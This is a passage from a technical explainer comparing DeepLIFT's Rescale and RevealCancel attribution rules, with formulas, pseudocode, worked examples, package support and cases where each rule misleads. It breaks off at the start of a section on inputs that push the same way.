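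The quantity min(P, N) is the amount that cancels inside the unit, and RevealCancel charges half of it to each side. Dividing by P and by −N gives the multipliers:

$$m^+ = 1-\tfrac12\min\!\left(1,\tfrac{N}{P}\right), \qquad m^- = \tfrac12\min\!\left(1,\tfrac{P}{N}\right).$$

So m⁺ lies between ½ and 1, and m⁻ lies between 0 and ½. The Rescale rule uses the same multiplier for both parts, which is 1 if P is larger than N and 0 if N is larger. In the table, P stays at 3 while N grows.

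| N | ReLU output | Rescale multiplier | Rescale scores | m⁺ | m⁻ | RevealCancel scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3, −1 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3, −2.9 | 0.517 | 0.5 | 1.55, −1.45 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.484 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.5, −1.5 |

Between N = 2.9 and N = 3.1 the unit's output barely changes, but the Rescale scores drop from about 3 in magnitude to 0. The RevealCancel scores hardly change. Once N exceeds P, they stay at 1.5 and −1.5 even though the unit is now off, however far below zero its input falls. This is desirable when two real signals cancel, as in a network that computes the minimum of two inputs, but not when the positive terms were only noise.

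The bounds of ½ hold only for a reference pre-activation of 0, which a unit with a bias will rarely have. With x⁰ = −2, P = 3 and N = 2, the ReLU's output rises above zero only when the positive terms are added first, and it then reaches 1. Averaging over the two orders gives the positive terms a share of ½ and the negative terms −½, so m⁺ is ⅙ and m⁻ is ¼. For any reference, both multipliers of a ReLU stay between 0 and 1, since they are averages of its slopes.

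### Why two groups?

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) defines a k-partition approximation to Shapley values that includes both DeepLIFT rules as special cases. It splits a unit's inputs into k groups, computes the groups' Shapley values exactly, and divides each group's value linearly among its members. Rescale is the case k = 1, and RevealCancel is the case k = 2 with zero as the threshold that separates the groups. Other thresholds and more groups are possible, but k groups take 2ᵏ evaluations of f at every unit. Giving each input its own group would produce the exact Shapley values, but for a unit with a thousand inputs this would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ evaluations.

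A ReLU with three terms, 3, 1 and −2, and a reference of 0 has an output of 2, and the scores come out as follows:

| Number of groups | Term 3 | Term 1 | Term −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Rescale) | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 (RevealCancel) | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 3 (exact Shapley value) | 2.33 | 0.83 | −1.17 |

All three rows add up to 2. Using two groups instead of one closes most of the gap to the exact answer in this example. The remaining gap exists because RevealCancel always adds the 3 and the 1 together, so it leaves out the orders in which the −2 is added between them.

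*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) distinguishes the two rules by what each explains exactly. Rescale explains the nonlinear function alone, then passes the result through the weighted sum. RevealCancel explains the nonlinear function and the two groups of inputs together, as a single function, which takes more computation.

### One backward pass with two multipliers

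We can compute Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ from absolute values, without sorting each unit's inputs into groups. The sum S of |wᵢΔaᵢ| over all inputs equals Δx⁺ − Δx⁻, and Δx equals Δx⁺ + Δx⁻, so Δx⁺ = (Δx + S)/2 and Δx⁻ = (Δx − S)/2. A similar method works in the backward pass. In the pseudocode below, W is a layer's weight matrix with one row per unit, |W| is the matrix of its weights' absolute values, `*` multiplies element by element and `@` is a matrix product.

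```
run the network on the reference, store a0 and x0 for each layer
run the network on the input,     store a  and x  for each layer
M = 1 for the output to explain, 0 for the others

for each layer (W, f), from the last to the first:
    da = a - a0
    dx = x - x0
    S  = |W| @ |da|
    dx_pos = (dx + S) / 2
    dx_neg = (dx - S) / 2

    dy_pos = (f(x0 + dx_pos) - f(x0) + f(x) - f(x0 + dx_neg)) / 2
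    dy_neg = (f(x0 + dx_neg) - f(x0) + f(x) - f(x0 + dx_pos)) / 2

    G_pos = M * dy_pos / dx_pos      # where 0/0, use the limit
    G_neg = M * dy_neg / dx_neg

    M = W.T @ (G_pos + G_neg)/2
        + sign(da) * (|W|.T @ (G_pos - G_neg)/2)

return M * (input - reference)
```

The last assignment turns `M` from the multipliers of a layer's outputs into the multipliers of its inputs. It covers all the cases of the Linear rule. If Δa is positive, a positive weight is multiplied by `G_pos` and a negative weight by `G_neg`. If Δa is negative, they swap. If Δa is 0, its sign is also 0, so the second term vanishes and the weight is multiplied by the average of `G_pos` and `G_neg`, which is the ½w rule. For a layer with no activation function, f is the identity and both multipliers are 1.

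The Rescale rule takes three matrix products per layer, one for each of the two forward runs and one for the backward pass. This version of RevealCancel takes five, plus two extra evaluations of f per unit. These counts don't depend on the number of inputs to the network, so the total computation remains a small multiple of what a gradient takes.

A small network shows the pass at work. It has two inputs, no biases and an all-zero reference, so the closed form applies everywhere:

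$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a_1 - a_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 a_2),$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + 4h_2 - h_3).$$

For the input (1, 2), the hidden units are h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 1, and the output is 1. The positive terms in the last unit add up to 2 and the negative ones to −1, so m⁺ = ¾ and m⁻ = ½. The multipliers from the hidden units to the output are then:

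- h₁ rose and has a positive weight, so its multiplier is 2 · ¾ = 1.5.
- h₃ rose and has a negative weight, so its multiplier is −1 · ½ = −0.5.
- h₂ didn't change, so its multiplier is 4 times the average of ¾ and ½, which is 2.5.

One layer down, each hidden unit multiplies this number by its own m⁺ and m⁻:

| Unit | P | N | m⁺ | m⁻ | Multiplier of the positive part | Multiplier of the negative part |
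|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 2 | ⅔ | ½ | 1 | 0.75 |
| h₂ | 1 | 2 | ½ | ¼ | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | unused | −0.5 | unused |

The input a₁ is in the positive group of h₁ and h₂, so its multiplier is 3 · 1 + 1 · 1.25 = 4.25. The input a₂ is in the negative group of h₁ and h₂ and the positive group of h₃, so its multiplier is −0.75 − 0.625 − 0.25 = −1.625. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 1 and 2, gives scores of 4.25 and −3.25, which add up to 1, as they should.

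The unit h₂, which was off both times, contributed 1.25 and −1.25 to these scores. If the Linear rule had given h₂ a multiplier of 0, the scores would have been 3 and −2, which also add up to 1, so both versions pass the summation check.

In this example, RevealCancel's scores are not close to the Shapley values of the whole network. Setting each input to its reference value in turn gives outputs of 10 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 2), so the Shapley values are 5.5 and −4.5. The Rescale rule gives 6 and −5, which is closer. RevealCancel is exact for the two groups at each unit, but at the last unit it treats h₁, h₂ and h₃ as if they could change separately, although all three depend on a₂. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes more generally that both rules give biased estimates of a network's Shapley values, because of the chain rule and the approximation at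 each unit. The size of the bias in trained networks has to be measured, and one hand-made network doesn't show which rule is generally less biased.

### Why a replaced gradient is not enough

Captum and similar libraries implement the Rescale rule by replacing the derivative at each activation function. The README of the deeplift package, the code that accompanies the 2017 paper, describes RevealCancel as "not easily implemented by overriding gradient operators", and the pseudocode shows why.

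One obstacle to implementing RevealCancel is that, in a framework such as PyTorch, the activation function receives only the summed input x. The override can compute Δx from x and x⁰, but not Δx⁺ and Δx⁻, because different pairs can have the same sum. For example, 3 − 2 and 30 − 29 both equal 1. Computing Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ requires the weights and inputs of the previous layer.

The other obstacle is that Captum's override takes and returns one number per unit, but RevealCancel has to return two. Even if the override could return two, the ordinary backward step of a weighted sum multiplies whatever arrives by Wᵀ, regardless of the sign of wᵢΔaᵢ. That step would compute the first term in the last assignment of the pseudocode but not the second. Under the Rescale rule, G_pos and G_neg are equal, so the second term is zero and omitting it has no effect.

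A programmer can get around this difficulty by combining the weighted sum and the activation function into a single operation with its own backward step. A unit's output carries only one multiplier, so the backward step takes in one number per unit and returns one per input. The software then has to know which activation belongs to which weighted sum. The deeplift package handles this by rebuilding the user's model out of its own layer objects, each with methods that return its positive and its negative multipliers.

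Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, give the same diagnosis. Hooks that modify automatic gradients suit methods that can handle each layer independently, which RevealCancel can't do. Their package, innsight, also rebuilds the model, and it pairs an activation with a weighted sum only if the activation is part of that layer or comes directly after it. If a normalisation step comes in between, as in the common sequence of convolution, batch normalisation and activation, innsight applies Rescale at those units even if the user asked for RevealCancel. Users can avoid this by folding the normalisation into the convolution's weights beforehand, since batch normalisation only scales and shifts each channel after training.

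### Which packages offer it

Only two of the packages covered here offer RevealCancel, and neither is the usual choice. The deeplift package can apply it at every layer, as the paper did for handwritten digits. Its mixed setting for genomics applies RevealCancel to fully connected layers and Rescale to convolutional layers. In May 2026 its README still listed Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14 as the tested versions, so running it requires a very old environment. The package supports networks of dense and convolutional layers with a few activation functions. According to the README, users with other architectures should use SHAP, DeepExplain or Captum, none of which has RevealCancel.

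innsight is a package for the R language. Its help page, *Deep learning important features (DeepLift)*, lists both rules, with Rescale as the default, and the same choice is available for DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many references. innsight accepts models from three R libraries, and also a plain list of layers, so weights trained in Python can be carried over by hand. It runs only on CPUs. Koenen and Wright compared it with the deeplift package on 1,600 small untrained networks, and for both rules differences of more than a millionth appeared only in networks with tanh units. That is good evidence that the two programs implement the same RevealCancel.

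(The formula printed in their appendix has a slip: its last term should contain the opposite part of Δx. Taken literally, the formula gives each part exactly half of Δy. The shares still sum to Δy, so code copied from the page would pass the usual check, even while giving negative terms a positive score.)

Like Captum, the other packages have only the Rescale rule:

- SHAP is the package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. Its *DeepExplainer* class has no argument for choosing a rule, and according to the deeplift README it matches DeepLIFT with Rescale on networks of weighted sums and one-input functions. The package itself is under active development, with SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) dating version 0.52.0 to 28 May.
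- DeepExplain, the library by Ancona and colleagues, offers DeepLIFT "in its first variant with Rescale rule" and runs only on TensorFlow 1, according to the copy of its README on ecosyste.ms' *DeepExplain* page.
- PyHealth, a Python library for medical models, has a newer implementation of its own, which covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh and also uses the single multiplier Δy/Δx.

So DeepLIFT scores for a current PyTorch model are almost certainly Rescale scores, whether or not the person reporting them names the rule.

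## When do the two rules give different answers?

How far the Rescale and RevealCancel scores differ at a nonlinear unit depends on how much its activation function bends over the range that the positive and negative terms cover. Most current software offers only the Rescale rule, so users can't easily compute the RevealCancel scores to check the difference.

### Conditions for agreement

The Rescale rule uses two values of the activation function, f(x⁰) and f(x). RevealCancel also uses f(x⁰ + P) and f(x⁰ − N), where P and N are again the sizes of the positive and the negative part. These two extra points are the highest and the lowest of the four, so the interval from x⁰ to x always lies inside the interval between them. Subtracting the Rescale formula for Δy⁺ from the RevealCancel formula gives

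$$\Delta y^+_{\text{RevealCancel}} - \Delta y^+_{\text{Rescale}} = \frac{P+N}{2}\left[\frac{f(x^0+P)-f(x^0-N)}{P+N} - \frac{f(x)-f(x^0)}{x-x^0}\right].$$

The first fraction is the average slope of f over the wide interval, and the second is its average slope over the narrow one, which is the Rescale multiplier. The negative parts differ by the same amount with the opposite sign, because both rules distribute the same total Δy. The two rules therefore agree at a unit if and only if the two average slopes are equal.

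This happens whenever P or N is zero. (Inputs that did not change are a small exception, because the average of m⁺ and m⁻ can differ from the Rescale multiplier even if one group is empty.)

The two rules also agree if f is a straight line over the wide interval. For a ReLU, that means the unit is on at all four points or off at all four. If a network contains only weighted sums, this holds everywhere, and both rules give the exact Shapley values. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proves this for a generalised form of Rescale.

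The two rules can also agree at a ReLU by coincidence. Let Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ be the sums of the positive and negative terms. The interval from x⁰ to x and the interval from x⁰ + Δx⁻ to x⁰ + Δx⁺ have the same midpoint, (x⁰ + x)/2. If this midpoint is 0, half of each interval lies above zero, so the ReLU has the same average slope over both and the rules agree. For example, with a reference pre-activation of −1 and terms of 3 and −1, both rules attribute 1.5 to the first term and −0.5 to the second.

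The sign of the midpoint also determines which rule gives the larger scores. If the midpoint is above zero, the share of the narrow interval above zero is at least as large as that of the wide one, so the Rescale scores are at least as large in magnitude as the RevealCancel scores. If it is below zero, the reverse holds. With a reference pre-activation of 0, Rescale gives the larger scores when the unit is on, and RevealCancel does when it is off.

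### The minimum of two inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues motivate RevealCancel with a network that computes the smaller of its two inputs:

$$o = \min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

The input i₁ reaches the output both directly and through the ReLU, while i₂ reaches it only through the ReLU. With (0, 0) as the reference and (5, 3) as the input, the ReLU receives the terms 5 and −3 and outputs 2, so the network outputs 5 − 2 = 3.

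| Step at (5, 3) | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers of the ReLU | 1 for both terms | m⁺ = 0.7, m⁻ = 0.5 |
| Contributions of i₁ and i₂ to the ReLU | 5 and −3 | 3.5 and −1.5 |
| Contributions to o through the ReLU | −5 and 3 | −3.5 and 1.5 |
| Direct contribution of i₁ | 5 | 5 |
| Final scores | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Rescale gives i₁ nothing, although the output would be 0 if i₁ were 0. At (3, 5) the ReLU is off, so its Rescale multiplier is 0, and i₁ and i₂ get scores of 3 and 0. Rescale therefore always assigns the whole output to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading because it ignores that i₂ affects the ReLU only by cancelling part of i₁. RevealCancel gives each input half of the minimum at both points.

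The rules do not disagree everywhere on this function:

| Input | Output | Rescale | RevealCancel and Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 3 | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| (3, 5) | 3 | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| (5, −3) | −3 | 0, −3 | 0, −3 |
| (−5, −3) | −5 | −5, 0 | −3.5, −1.5 |

In the third row, both terms push the ReLU up, so the negative group is empty and the rules agree. They differ only if the inputs have the same sign, which gives the ReLU one positive and one negative term. RevealCancel matches the Shapley value in every row because the network has one ReLU with two terms, so no mixed effect has to be split among several members of a group.

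Gradient×input and Integrated Gradients fail in the same way as Rescale. At (5, 3) the gradient is 0 for i₁ and 1 for i₂, so gradient×input gives 0 and 3. Integrated Gradients also gives 0 and 3, crediting only the smaller input, as it did at (1, 3).

Shrikumar and colleagues also list Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU. It too credits only one input, but for a different reason. The signal that reaches this ReLU from the output is −1, so the method discards it and assigns 0 to i₂, even when i₂ is the smaller input.

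Switching off one input at a time gives yet another answer. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0, so each gets a score of 3, and the scores add up to 6, twice the change in output.

Rescale can also give equal inputs unequal scores. At (3, 3) the ReLU's pre-activation is 0, the same as on the reference, so Rescale uses the ReLU's gradient at 0. PyTorch and TensorFlow set that gradient to 0, which gives i₁ a score of 3 and i₂ a score of 0, even though the function is symmetric in them. A different convention for the gradient would change these scores. RevealCancel gives each input half the total. Equal inputs arise easily when the inputs are binary, because the minimum is then the logical AND and the inputs are equal whenever both are 1.

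### The jump at a zero reference

Near the line i₁ = i₂, a tiny change in the inputs moves all of the Rescale attribution from one input to the other. The scores are 0 and 2.99 at (3.01, 2.99) and 2.99 and 0 at (2.99, 3.01), even though the output is the same at both points.

With a reference pre-activation of 0, a ReLU's Rescale multiplier falls from 1 to 0 once the negative terms outweigh the positive ones. Terms of 5 and −4.9 give an output of 0.1, and Rescale scores them 5 and −4.9. Terms of 5 and −5.1 give an output of 0, and Rescale scores both 0. The RevealCancel scores change only slightly, from 2.55 and −2.45 to 2.5 and −2.5.

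Shrikumar and colleagues recommend differences from a reference partly because they are continuous where the gradient is not. The total that DeepLIFT attributes is continuous, and in this example it only falls from 0.1 to 0. The score in their thresholding example, where a single input accounts for the whole change, is also continuous. But when several terms nearly cancel, their separate scores need not be.

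A nonzero reference removes the jump, but the change can still be steep. In the next table, the positive term is always 5, and the negative term brings the pre-activation to 0.1 or −0.1.

| Reference pre-activation | Rescale score of the 5 at x = 0.1 | at x = −0.1 | RevealCancel score of the 5 at x = 0.1 | at x = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.55 | 2.5 |
| −0.01 | 4.55 | 0 | 2.545 | 2.495 |
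| −0.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.45 |
| −1 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.05 | 2 |

With a reference of −0.01, the Rescale score is continuous, but it rises from 0 to 4.55 as the pre-activation rises from 0 to 0.1. RevealCancel's score changes by 0.05 in every row, half the change in the output.

Ancona and colleagues found that in a ReLU network without biases, Rescale with a zero reference is equivalent to gradient×input, so its attributions jump where the ReLU's gradient does. If the network has biases, a first-layer unit's pre-activation on an all-zero reference equals its bias, so the units with biases nearest zero come closest to jumping.

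Cancellation can inflate Rescale scores even when the activation function is smooth. Suppose the terms 5 and −4.9 enter a sigmoid with a reference pre-activation of 0. The output rises from 0.5 to 0.525. Rescale gives the terms 1.25 and −1.22, so each score is larger in magnitude than the sigmoid's range of 1. RevealCancel gives 0.51 and −0.48. Its group totals cannot exceed the activation function's range, because each is the average of two actual changes in the function's value.

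RevealCancel is not smooth everywhere, though. In a deeper network it has a jump of its own, at hidden units whose output is close to the reference value. Take

$$h = a_1 - a_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + a_3 - a_4),$$

with all references at zero, a₁ = 3, a₃ = 2 and a₄ = 1. If a₂ is 2.99, then h is 0.01 and belongs to the positive group, whose multiplier is about 0.75. If a₂ is 3.01, then h is −0.01 and belongs to the negative group, whose multiplier is 0.5. The score of a₁ drops from 2.25 to 1.5, while the output only moves from 1.01 to 0.99. Rescale gives a₁ a score of 3 in both cases, because the ReLU stays on.

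### How the rules divide an interaction

Interactions explain more generally why the two rules differ. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) rewrote fourteen attribution methods as different ways of dividing up the same Taylor series. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* is the extended version.

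Consider a single unit as a function of the terms t₁, …, tₙ that enter it, so that its output is f(x⁰ + t₁ + … + tₙ). A Taylor expansion around the reference turns this into a sum of products such as t₁³ or t₁²t₂, each with a coefficient. A product that contains only one of the terms is an independent effect, and a product of several is an interaction. The two rules treat most of these products alike:

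- An independent effect goes entirely to its own term.
- An interaction among terms of the same sign is divided by exponent, so t₁ gets two thirds of t₁²t₂.

The two rules differ on interactions between positive and negative terms. Rescale divides these interactions by exponent too, while RevealCancel gives half of each to the positive group and half to the negative group, and uses the exponents only to divide each half within its group.

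The function f(x) = x³ with a reference of 0 shows the effect. If the terms are t₁ = 2 and t₂ = −1, the output is 1.

| Part of (t₁ + t₂)³ | Value | Share of t₁ under Rescale | Share of t₁ under RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁³ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3t₁²t₂ | −12 | −8 | −6 |
| 3t₁t₂² | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| t₂³ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The other term gets what is left, −1 under Rescale and −4 under RevealCancel. Both results match the formulas for the two rules. (Readers who consult the worked polynomial in the 2021 paper should know that it gives x₃ a share of two products that do not contain x₃. The paper's own theorem gives it none.)

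For a quadratic function, the only interactions are products like t₁t₂, in which both exponents are 1. Dividing them by exponent gives each term half, which is also what RevealCancel does, so the rules always agree. The disagreement starts with the third-order terms. For a smooth activation and small changes, the difference between the two values of Δy⁺ is approximately

$$\frac{f'''(c)}{12}\,P\,N\,(P+N),$$

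where c is the midpoint between x⁰ and x. For the cubic, f‴ is 6 and the formula gives exactly the 3 that separates the two scores of t₁. For a sigmoid with a reference of 0 and terms of 1 and −0.5, the positive term gets 0.245 under Rescale and 0.238 under RevealCancel. The product P·N means that the gap shrinks quickly if either group is small.

The Taylor argument does not strictly apply to a ReLU, which has no derivative at its bend. Both papers suggest using softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, as a guide. But the Taylor series around 0 of softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), converges only for changes smaller than π, and the range is even smaller for sharper versions that are closer to the ReLU. The numerical checks in the longer paper cover seven of the fourteen methods. They leave out both DeepLIFT rules because the theorems for layer-by-layer methods describe only one step of the backward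 pass.

The total interaction between the two groups needs no series, however. It is

$$J = f(x) - f(x^0+P) - f(x^0-N) + f(x^0),$$

the part of the output change that remains after subtracting what each group would do alone. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods* proves that the sum of the Taylor interactions equals this quantity, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend. RevealCancel gives each group its own effect plus J/2, for any activation function.

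The interaction J also explains the jump. With the terms 5 and −4.9, the positive term alone would raise the ReLU's output by 5 and the negative term alone would do nothing, so J is 0.1 − 5 = −4.9. Rescale assigns all of J to the negative term. With 5 and −5.1, J is −5, and Rescale assigns all of it to the positive term, whose score falls from 5 to 0. J barely changes, but all of it moves from one term to the other. In the min network, either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the entire output of 3 is interaction, and Rescale gives all of it to the smaller input.

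*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods* also proposes three principles for a faithful attribution. The method should account for nearly all of the Taylor series, assign no part of an interaction to an input outside that interaction, and distribute every effect completely. Both DeepLIFT rules satisfy all three, so the principles give no reason to prefer either rule.

Deng and colleagues state that RevealCancel's way of sharing is closer to the Shapley value's, which divides each interaction equally among all the terms involved. This is true of products of two terms with opposite signs, but not of every product. If t₁ and t₂ are positive and t₃ is negative, the Shapley value and Rescale both give each term a third of the product t₁t₂t₃, while RevealCancel gives t₃ a half and the other two a quarter each.

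In the one direct test of a single unit, RevealCancel still did better overall. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, took ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), drew 100 random inputs with values between −1000 and 1000, and measured each rule's average distance from the exact Shapley values with zero as the reference. A modified RevealCancel rule of their own was much closer than Rescale and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. One input, worked out by hand, shows typical sizes:

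| Input | Value | Rescale | RevealCancel | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 600 | 600 | 433 | 475 |
| x₂ | 300 | 300 | 217 | 242 |
| x₃ | −400 | −400 | −233 | −275 |
| x₄ | −200 | −200 | −117 | −142 |

The output rises from 100 to 400, and each column of scores adds up to 300. Rescale's scores differ from the Shapley values by 92 on average, and RevealCancel's by 33. Rescale overstates the size of every score because the unit is active at both the reference and the actual input, which makes the multiplier 1. RevealCancel understates the size of every score. A test on one unit is weak evidence about deep networks, where errors from many units combine.

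### The case for Rescale's answer

Calling Rescale's scores of 0 and 3 a failure assumes that the Shapley value is the right standard. The scores can also be judged by whether they identify the input that limits the output. At (5, 3), raising i₁ does nothing, while raising i₂ from 3 to 4 raises the output from 3 to 4. Someone who wants to increase the output should change i₂, and Rescale gives i₂ all the credit. RevealCancel scores the two inputs equally, so it doesn't identify the limiting input.

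Sundararajan and colleagues found the choice between the two answers partly subjective. They call the smaller input in their min example the "critical variable". Their worry about mixtures of the input and the reference also applies here, because the Shapley value uses the outputs at (5, 0) and (0, 3). Those outputs may mean little if one input can't sensibly be absent while the other is present.

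Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attributions, which describe the effect of tiny changes around the input, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Which input limits the output is a local question. At (5, 3), the gradient is 0 for i₁ and 1 for i₂, which identifies i₂ as the limit without a reference. The answer changes once i₂ passes 5, because i₁ then becomes the limit, and a score of 0 for i₁ doesn't indicate this.

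Rescale is also unreliable for the local question. If the reference changes from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and the input stays at (5, 3), the output still goes from 0 to 3, but the ReLU's pre-activation now goes from −2 to 2, so its multiplier is ½. Rescale gives i₁ a score of 2.5 and i₂ a score of 0.5, although i₂ still limits the output. RevealCancel, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same scores. So Rescale identifies the limiting input for references like (0, 0), where the same input stays smaller all the way from the reference to the input.

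Which question matters depends on the application. Deng and colleagues give an example for each way of sharing. They say investors in a joint project may expect returns in proportion to what they put in, but they think neighbouring pixels should get similar scores whatever their brightness. If a DNA model responds only when two short sequence patterns are both present, a biologist would want to see both, and a score of zero for one would hide the model's dependence on it.

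## When does RevealCancel mislead?

RevealCancel scores a unit partly by two outputs that the unit never produced, the ones it would give with only the positive terms or only the negative terms. These hypothetical outputs let the rule handle the minimum of two inputs well, but they also cause its worst scores.

### Noise below a threshold

Take a ReLU with a pre-activation of −5 on the reference. On the actual input the positive terms add 8 and the negative terms subtract 7, so the pre-activation moves to −4 and the unit stays off. The Rescale multiplier is 0 and every term gets 0. RevealCancel also evaluates the ReLU at −5 + 8 = 3, where the output would be 3:

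$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12[3-0]+\tfrac12[0-0] = 1.5, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12[0-0]+\tfrac12[0-3] = -1.5.$$

So the unit's inputs receive 1.5 and −1.5, although the unit is off on both the reference and the input. For any ReLU that is off both times, the positive terms receive ½·max(0, x⁰ + P) and the negative terms receive the negative of that amount. Both shares are zero if the positive terms alone would not turn the unit on.

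Units with many inputs pass that test too easily. Suppose 100 terms of size 0.2 enter the same ReLU, half of them positive and half negative. They cancel, so the pre-activation is still −5. The positive half adds up to 10, so RevealCancel assigns it 2.5 and assigns the negative half −2.5. With 200 such terms, it would assign 7.5 and −7.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe this weakness. If an input below a unit's threshold is only noise, they would want its positive and negative parts both to get 0, as under the Rescale rule. They expect such noise in convolutional layers, which slide the same small set of weights (a filter) along the input and often act as pattern detectors. When a filter doesn't detect its pattern, its inputs should get no credit.

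A made-up detector for the DNA pattern GATAA shows the size of the effect. It adds 1 for each matching letter, subtracts 1 for each mismatch, then subtracts 2 from the total, so it fires on four or five matches. The reference is the letter frequencies from the paper's simulated DNA (0.3 for A and T, 0.2 for C and G), which give a pre-activation of −4.2.

| Window | Matches | Pre-activation | Output | Rescale, positive and negative share | RevealCancel, positive and negative share |
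|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATAA | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| GATAC | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.21, −0.21 | 1.55, −0.55 |
| GATCC | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.6, −0.6 |
| GACCC | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.15, −0.15 |
| GCCCC | 1 | −5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the third row the detector does not activate, but RevealCancel still gives G, A and T scores of about 0.18, 0.16 and 0.16 and each C a score of −0.24. On average, a random sequence of 200 letters with these frequencies contains about 22 windows with exactly three matches and only 0.3 full matches. Each three-match window adds a small pattern of positive and negative scores, and a reader could mistake some of these patterns for weak binding sites.

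### The mixed setting for DNA models

Shrikumar and colleagues address this problem by using Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected (dense) layers, where every unit receives all the outputs of the layer below. On their simulated sequences, this produced less noise than using RevealCancel everywhere. One network can use both rules because each satisfies summation-to-delta at the units where it is applied.

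The split matches what the layers do in such a model. The dense layer combines detections, for example when the output should be high only if two motifs are both present. There, Rescale may give all the credit to one motif, as it does with the minimum. RevealCancel passes some credit back to detectors that were off on both the reference and the input, because the Linear rule gives unchanged units a multiplier of ½w. At the detector's own ReLU, the Rescale multiplier is 0 and blocks that credit.

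The DeepLIFT package calls this setting `DeepLIFT_GenomicsDefault` and uses it in its quickstart example, so someone who copies the example gets the mixed rule even if the model has nothing to do with DNA. The argument for Rescale depends on an assumption about what convolutional layers do, and that assumption may not hold in a network with several of them. A later layer may combine patterns that earlier layers found, much as a dense layer does, and Rescale could then hide one of two patterns that the unit needs.

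Sometimes we want to explain why a detector is silent. If a mutation turned GATAA into GATCC, a biologist may want to know why the protein no longer binds. RevealCancel correctly gives the two Cs negative scores, while Rescale gives them zero. But it is better to use the unmutated sequence as the reference. The detector's output then falls from 3 to 0, all the terms are negative, and both rules give each mutated position −1.5.

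### Large inputs that cancel

The same mechanism gives large scores when two large terms cancel. If +100 and −100 enter a ReLU with a reference pre-activation of 0, the output doesn't change and RevealCancel gives the terms 50 and −50. It would be wrong to conclude that Rescale always avoids this, because its scores depend on whether the unit is on:

| Reference pre-activation | Output, before and after | Rescale | RevealCancel |
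|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 47.5, −47.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 50, −50 |
| 5 | 5 | 100, −100 | 52.5, −52.5 |

In the last row, Δx is 0, so Rescale falls back on the gradient, which is 1, and passes both terms on unchanged. RevealCancel's scores are about half as large.

With one positive and one negative term, RevealCancel computes the unit's exact Shapley values, so the scores of 50 and −50 are not approximation errors. Any objection to them also applies to the Shapley value.

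Whether a cancelled input is important is easier to discuss with an example. Suppose a model predicts the harm to a patient as

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{toxin} - \text{antidote}) + \text{infection},$$

with toxin and antidote both at 100, infection at 10, and zeros as the reference. The predicted harm is 10. RevealCancel gives the toxin 50, the antidote −50 and the infection 10, while Rescale gives 0, 0 and 10.

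The case for RevealCancel is strongest for the antidote. Without the antidote, the harm would rise from 10 to 110, but a doctor who relied on Rescale's score of 0 might think it safe to stop giving it. RevealCancel's negative score is a useful warning against stopping.

However, all the harm this patient suffers comes from the infection, which ranks last by the size of its score. The toxin gets 50, even though removing it would change nothing because the antidote already neutralises it. Someone using these scores to choose a treatment would therefore consider the infection last.

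I think whether RevealCancel misleads depends on whether the two inputs can change separately. An antidote can change separately because a doctor can withdraw it. But if two columns record the same temperature and the network subtracts one from the other, one column is never at 100 while the other is at 0. The scores of 50 and −50 then describe a situation that no real input produces. Adding the scores of such inputs solves the problem, because 50 − 50 = 0. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* uses the same sum to score groups of features, such as sets of related genes.

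Taking absolute values before adding has the opposite effect, since the pair then counts for 100. The DeepLIFT README suggests ranking inputs by the average magnitude of their scores when selecting features. With RevealCancel, two columns that always cancel could rank highest, even though removing both would not change the model's predictions.

### Inputs that push the same way

RevealCancel can also miss a dependence between inputs altogether. Its two groups separate positive terms from negative ones, so it sees cancellation but not cooperation. Take

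$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 + i_2 - 10)$$

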